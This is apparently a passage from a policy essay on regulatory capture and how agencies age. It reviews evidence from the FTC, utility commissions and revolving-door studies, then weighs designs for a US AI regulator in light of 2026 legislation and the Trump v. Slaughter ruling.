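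The FTC is Weingast's best evidence that an agency can recover. In the 1950s and 1960s, its most important work was enforcing the Robinson-Patman Act, a Depression-era law that protected small firms from larger competitors at consumers' expense. The agency spent a growing share of its budget on fur and textile labels, and it filed complaints about "Navy shoes" that the Navy had not made. The share of its resources spent on antitrust fell from 48 percent in the mid-1960s to 32 percent in 1970.

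In 1969 two reports attacked nearly everything the Federal Trade Commission did. One came from a group working with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the other from the American Bar Association at President Nixon's request. Nixon appointed a series of activist chairmen, who reorganized the agency. From 1972 to 1976 the commission asked for 16 percent more antitrust money each year, and Congress gave it 27 percent more. It brought cases against eight oil refiners and the four largest makers of breakfast cereal. It had let many firms off with a promise to behave, but the number of such promises it accepted fell from 511 in 1969 to one in 1974. Fur and textile work shrank from 11 percent of its resources in 1969 to less than 1 percent in 1975.

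The FTC was fifty-five years old when the two reports appeared, so its revival refutes the strict reading of the life-cycle theory, in which decline is permanent. The revival counts less against Bernstein's own view, because he thought a scandal could force politicians to reconsider an agency's purpose, and the two reports had much the same effect.

Weingast had no breakdown of the antitrust cases by type, and he conceded that the commission might have spent the new money on protecting small firms more actively. He finished the thesis in 1977, too early to say whether the revival would last, though his model implies that it would last only as long as voters cared.

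### Do long terms make regulators lenient?

If capture grows out of repeated dealings, as in Martimort's model, regulators who serve longer terms should be easier for firms to win over. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) tested this idea on the state commissions that regulate US electric utilities. When a utility's costs fall, its commission ought to open a review and lower its rates, but a commission that wants to please the utility can do nothing. If firms can more easily influence commissioners with long terms, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews when costs are falling.

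Leaver thought honest regulators might be lenient for another reason, fear of embarrassment. A utility knows its own costs better than the commission does, so it can publicize the mistake when the commission is too tough and stay silent when the commission is too generous. Capable commissioners have little to fear from this, but those who doubt their own judgment can protect their reputations by being generous. Leaver expected commissioners with longer terms to worry less about their reputations and therefore to hold more reviews when costs fall.

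The results supported Leaver's explanation. Moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 12 percentage points where operating costs were lowest, and had no effect where they were highest. Each additional year in the term was also associated with household prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Leaver put the saving at around $20 per household a year, but that figure is based on about 31,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly three times what a typical American household uses, so $7 is probably closer.

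States choose their own term lengths, and states with long terms may differ in other ways, although Leaver used statistical methods to correct for this. The study is also better evidence about bribery than about capture in general, because a utility that frightens commissioners by threatening bad publicity is still changing policy through its own efforts.

### Do outside jobs make regulators lenient?

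Most research on the revolving door looks at regulators who have already left for industry. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) studied US federal employees who were still in office. Senior employees are barred from lobbying their former agency or advising foreign entities for a year after leaving, but only if their base salary reaches a certain threshold. Those hoping for a private job therefore have a reason to keep their salary just below the threshold.

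Using payroll records from 2004 to 2021, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found unusual clusters of employees just under the threshold at 35 agencies. They estimated that 31 percent of the regulators there held their pay down by an average of about $11,000, for example by giving up promotions. The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013, and a significant cluster appeared there only afterward. This is strong evidence that staff were responding to the ban and cared about outside jobs.

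The evidence that these employees regulated more gently is weaker. Agencies with clusters imposed 51 percent fewer paperwork regulations than other agencies, and those regulations cost less to comply with. But the agencies differ in many other ways, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues warn that whatever leads employees to stay under the threshold could itself reduce regulation. Some estimates also changed substantially between drafts. Four months earlier, Kalmenovitz and colleagues had reported clusters at only 13 agencies and a sacrifice of 5 percent of potential pay, compared with 15 percent in the later draft. The 51 percent figure did not change even though the number of agencies with clusters nearly tripled, which is a reason to treat it with caution.

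The clusters were concentrated in agencies that elected officials supervise least, such as those that can issue rules without White House review. This is consistent with Bernstein's view that independence made commissions weaker. Another possible explanation is that working at a powerful agency gives people skills that firms will pay more for.

Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about agency heads. They traced the careers of those who led 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Agencies whose heads had worked in the private sector brought 53 percent more enforcement actions and were more active in writing new rules. Their rules were also more complicated, and Duchin and Wang suggest that this complexity may make a regulator's knowledge more valuable to a later employer. Presidents choose agency heads, though, and may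 pick people with business experience for agencies that are about to be busy.

Both results could be true, since employees protecting a future job may behave differently from a chief who has already had a career in business. Neither study bears directly on aging, because neither shows that revolving-door moves become more common as an agency gets older.

### Survival and independence

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, studied US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. They found that the risk of abolition rose at first, peaked about five years after an agency's creation, and then declined. Political scientists had long assumed that the risk fell steadily with age, because agencies build ties with the groups they serve and those groups defend them.

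Their explanation is that politicians learn about an agency mainly from occasional bad news. Abolishing it is expensive and hard to undo, so politicians wait until they have seen enough bad news. The expense may also explain why they abolished fewer agencies when the deficit was high, although they usually justify abolition as a way to save money.

Surviving its first decade does not show that an agency is independent of industry. The firms it regulates may be helping it survive, as the railroads did when they fought to keep the ICC out of an executive department. An agency may also be abolished while its work continues. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, and gave its regulatory duties to a new Office of Thrift Supervision and other bodies. An agency's age is therefore harder to define than the life-cycle theory assumes, since a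 new office can take over regulation that is decades old. Abolition can also bias the evidence. If Congress abolishes the agencies that fail worst, a study of the survivors will understate how much agencies decline with age.

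## Designing an AI regulator that lasts and resists capture

Bernstein's theory suggests that public alarm about AI will lead Congress to create a regulator, and then the alarm will fade. The AI companies will remain, and they will have money, expertise and the jobs that the regulator's staff may want next. The regulator will therefore drift toward the companies unless its design prevents this. Bernstein had railroads and airlines in mind, so applying his stages to AI is an inference. The studies of aging agencies also found no regular decline, so the argument supports a weaker conclusion than his, that an AI regulator's drift is possible but not inevitable.

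### Public alarm and the companies' own proposals

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that, from the printing press onward, people have marveled at new technologies, then feared them, then regulated them. By September 2026 Congress was under pressure to regulate AI, and McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to act, though perhaps not quickly. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

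The alarm has not yet produced a federal regulator. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. After the November elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) said that many members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation, but that any law would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. The states have regulated first, as they did with the railroads. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will soon require developers to hire independent auditors (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

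Bernstein expected an industry to resist regulation at this stage, but some AI companies are asking for it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that brokerage firms fund and that regulates them under SEC supervision. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit their most advanced models for testing up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised the plan. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

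Stigler would have seen this as an industry acquiring its own regulation, and Dickinson, citing Stigler, expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. The companies had a motive. In June the government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request. Both companies thought the demands excessive. A predictable review that the industry helped to design would probably suit them better. It might also give them an advantage over start-ups, for which a thirty-day wait is harder.

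But the industry isn't united. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite a report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Executives may also support testing because they fear an accident or a reckless competitor. Carpenter and Moss would ask for proof that policy had moved away from the public interest, and nobody can supply such proof for a regulator that does not exist.

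### Will the attention last?

Federal AI policy has already changed direction once. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the government revoked a 2023 executive order on AI safety and replaced it with a deregulatory program. In 2025, the government turned its AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), toward standards and innovation. Both moves followed a change of president, and pressure on Congress grew afterward, so they are poor evidence that the public loses interest.

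Financial regulation has a longer record. After the 2008 crisis, Congress set up a council that can place stricter rules on financial companies whose failure would endanger the rest. Mehta reports that the council tightened its process for choosing these companies in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to undo part of the change. This back-and-forth fits Weingast's political cycles model better than it fits a steady decline with age.

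AI may also hold attention longer than railroads did. The ICC could permanently settle the shippers' worst complaints, but AI companies keep releasing models with new abilities, and each release can revive old fears. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials and business leaders with its hacking ability.

Attention to AI does not always help a regulator, though. In July 2026 a strong new Chinese model set off a fall in AI-related stocks. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by seeking government approval of models. Claims Journal reports that officials then hurried to give the industry more certainty. A regulator could lose political support while the public remained fascinated by AI, because people came to worry more about China than about safety.

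### What the companies would still control

The claim that companies will keep most of the expertise is the best supported part of the argument. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* called people who can test advanced models properly the scarcest resource, and said their expertise was concentrating in private firms. Outside testers see a model only if the company agrees, under a confidentiality agreement that covers one release at a time. The science of testing is also unsettled. Models outgrow the standard tests, and a certificate can go out of date when a company changes the model. A company that dislikes a finding will therefore have many grounds to dispute it, and the regulator may need the company's help to answer.

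Congress has little technical help of its own. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) calls for Congress to rebuild the in-house technology office it lost in 1995 under Newt Gingrich. Such an office could help committees judge whether a regulator is doing its job, which might matter most after the public has stopped paying attention.

It is less certain that outside jobs will make the staff more lenient, because the evidence on the revolving door is mixed and comes from other agencies. AI companies will also face organized opponents. The administration's plan was partly meant to satisfy Wall Street firms that worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks, and these firms have the money and lawyers to watch a regulator for years. Like the commercial shippers who once supported the ICC, they could withdraw their support if the regulator solved their problem and neglected everyone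 else's.

### The Supreme Court and independence

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision that had protected the independent commissions. The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, arose from Trump's dismissal of the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these, and told them instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

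The Court held, six to three, that this limit on removal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must answer to the voters for how officials use it and so must be able to dismiss them. The 1935 Court had treated the FTC's work as mainly legislative and judicial, but Roberts pointed out that the commission writes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them under about 80 statutes. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution's text, its history and the Court's precedents all allow Congress to limit the grounds for removing commissioners, Ballotpedia reports.

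The majority did not decide whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power, or whether the Federal Reserve is a special case. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that, in a separate ruling that day, the Court found that Trump had not given a Federal Reserve official a proper chance to contest her dismissal. An AI regulator that wrote rules and fined companies would almost certainly fall under the FTC ruling.

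The legal scholar Cass Sunstein nevertheless sees a good argument in principle for independence. In September, his *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) proposed a five-member body, arguing that several members deliberate better than one and that independence reduces political pressure. He thought Congress probably could not make the body independent. A president could instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause, though no court would enforce the promise.

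Bernstein would have doubted the goal itself, since he thought independence left a commission without a political defender against Congress and the industry. The majority in *Slaughter* came close to his view when it warned, quoting an earlier opinion, that freedom from the president often brings only "increased subservience to congressional direction".

A president would find it harder to use Sunstein's commission to reward or punish particular companies, whereas Bernstein worried about what happens when no president cares about the regulator. The events of 2026 support Sunstein's concern more. Officials restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June, then lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart, citing two legal scholars, consider this style of regulation less transparent and less stable than ordinary rules. Bernstein's remedy also needs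 a president who wants to defend the regulator, but in September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

The older evidence is mixed. State utility commissioners with longer terms were tougher on companies, but the federal employees who seemed most interested in outside jobs worked mostly in agencies with the least political supervision. The ruling has removed much of the choice anyway. Congress can still give a commission five members and staggered terms, but a president could replace all five. That makes it easier both to revive a passive commission and to ruin a vigorous one.

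### The risk of excessive strictness

Most critics of the Sanders and Casar bill fear that it would do too much. It would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and companies would then need a charter from the department, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits of superintelligence, including the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

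Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. If so, the department would first have to decide which existing products to prosecute. It would probably spend its early years in court, as the ICC did, or leave the ban unenforced.

The computing threshold may become outdated too. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expected the cost of any given AI capability to fall about tenfold in a year. A fixed threshold therefore comes to cover smaller and smaller firms, which may be unable to afford compliance. It can also miss dangerous systems, because developers have found ways to improve a model that add little to the computing used in its original training. Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of individual models.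 Bernstein noticed a similar lag in the laws that created the commissions.

Each month of the pause would also cost AI companies money, whereas the regulated firms Bernstein described gained from delay in the courts. AI companies would therefore press a new and inexperienced department to finish quickly, and might accept almost any rules that ended the pause. Strict powers at the start thus don't guarantee that a regulator will be free of early industry influence.

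### Four designs

A fourth option, besides Sunstein's commission, a FINRA-style body and a new department, is to rely on private auditors or regulators. Ball would have the government authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Mehta describes a related proposal by Hadfield and Clark (2023), in which licensed private regulators compete for developers' business while the government sets the required outcomes and audits the regulators. A bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill grew out of the broader Great American AI Act. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the draft of that act would write CAISI into law within the Commerce Department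 and provide for independent verification organizations.

| Design | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who supplies expertise | Who could revive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's AI commission | Presumably the president, with Senate consent | Possibly AI companies; Sunstein is undecided | Its own investigators, plus reports from companies | The president, by replacing members, or Congress |
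| FINRA-style body | Unsettled; Hassabis wants a board of independent experts | Industry under Hassabis's plan; unsettled in the administration's | Specialists paid from industry fees, with help from national laboratories | The federal agency that supervises it |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence | The president, with Senate consent | Presumably Congress | Its staff and a board of outside experts, plus companies' development plans | The president or Congress |
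| Private auditors or competing regulators | Their owners, subject to government approval | Mostly the companies they inspect | Private specialists | The government, by withdrawing approval or admitting a competitor |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, describes the department as a cabinet-level agency but doesn't explain how Congress would fund it. Putting a cabinet secretary in charge comes closest to Bernstein's advice, since the president could hardly disown a failure. This arrangement would also depend the most on who won the last election.

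A private body would not escape the president's influence either. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, and that federal courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. After *Slaughter*, the president can presumably dismiss the supervisors. The two accounts of the administration's plan disagree about who would supervise the private body. Bloomberg's sources named the SEC, while Gadinis wrote in September that the body would report to a Treasury official. Ramzanali and Lenhart also cite Better Markets, an advocacy group, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC supervision.

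They would prefer Congress to create a new expert agency with a much wider remit, including safety testing, competition and the protection of personal data. Their reason is that AI companies rely on cloud computing, search engines and data markets that the government never properly regulated. A wide remit might also protect the agency from capture, because an agency that oversees many industries depends less on any one of them. That protection may be small here, because Google and Microsoft are powerful in several of those markets and the agency would still deal with them repeatedly.

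### Paying for the regulator without losing it

Hassabis wants industry funding because testers and computing power are expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this with credit ratings, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. That arrangement damaged public trust in the 2008 crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but they can acquire conflicts of interest over time, which critics call "composition drift". This drift resembles the gradual change Bernstein described and can happen without any change in the formal rules.

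The Council would have only neutral funders pay for defining what counts as safe, while companies would pay for shared testing equipment. This seems better than a single industry-funded body, because a company that threatened to withhold money could delay the tests but not rewrite the standard. Someone would still have to find neutral funders who stay interested for decades.

If private regulators compete, the government can close one that goes easy on its clients and let the others take over, which is much simpler than abolishing a federal agency. But developers may choose the most lenient regulator. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but they depend on a government overseer that could itself lose interest. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer that feared inspection more than lawsuits could stay out.

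International accounting standards come from a private body that became more independent with age. Gadinis recounts that accountants' professional bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for 25 years. The SEC refused to recognize its standards unless it changed. In 2001 its members became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The committee reformed because it badly wanted recognition that the SEC could withhold. An AI standards body would need similar outside pressure, and the White House may not apply it, because it wants AI companies to beat China. Companies also still choose and pay the auditors who apply accounting standards, so reforming the standard-setter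 solves only part of the problem.

Another approach is to write rules that tighten without anyone's decision. Mehta proposes this for the systems that AI companies use internally, borrowing from bank regulation. One of the measures estimates how far the harm from a faulty model m could spread:

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m),

where C is the effective computing power used in training, and A and R score the model's autonomy and reach from 0 to 1. Models with higher scores would need more testing, audits and isolation. Such a rule could keep working after the public had lost interest. But A and R are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If the leading systems became twice as autonomous and twice as widespread, an unchanged model's A and R would each fall by half, and its score would fall to a quarter. The requirements could loosen as the industry advanced,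 with no lobbying at all.

Waiting to revive a weak regulator may also do more damage with AI than it did with the FTC, which recovered after fifty-five years. Suppose, for illustration, that restricting a type of AI system would prevent harm worth 100 and would cost 2 for every thousand businesses that use it. With 10,000 users, the restriction costs 20 and is well worth it. If the number of users doubles each year, the cost rises to 80 after two years and 160 after three, which is more than the harm prevented. The harm may also grow with use, in which case the restriction would still be worthwhile, but even then eight times as many businesses would have a reason to oppose it after three years.
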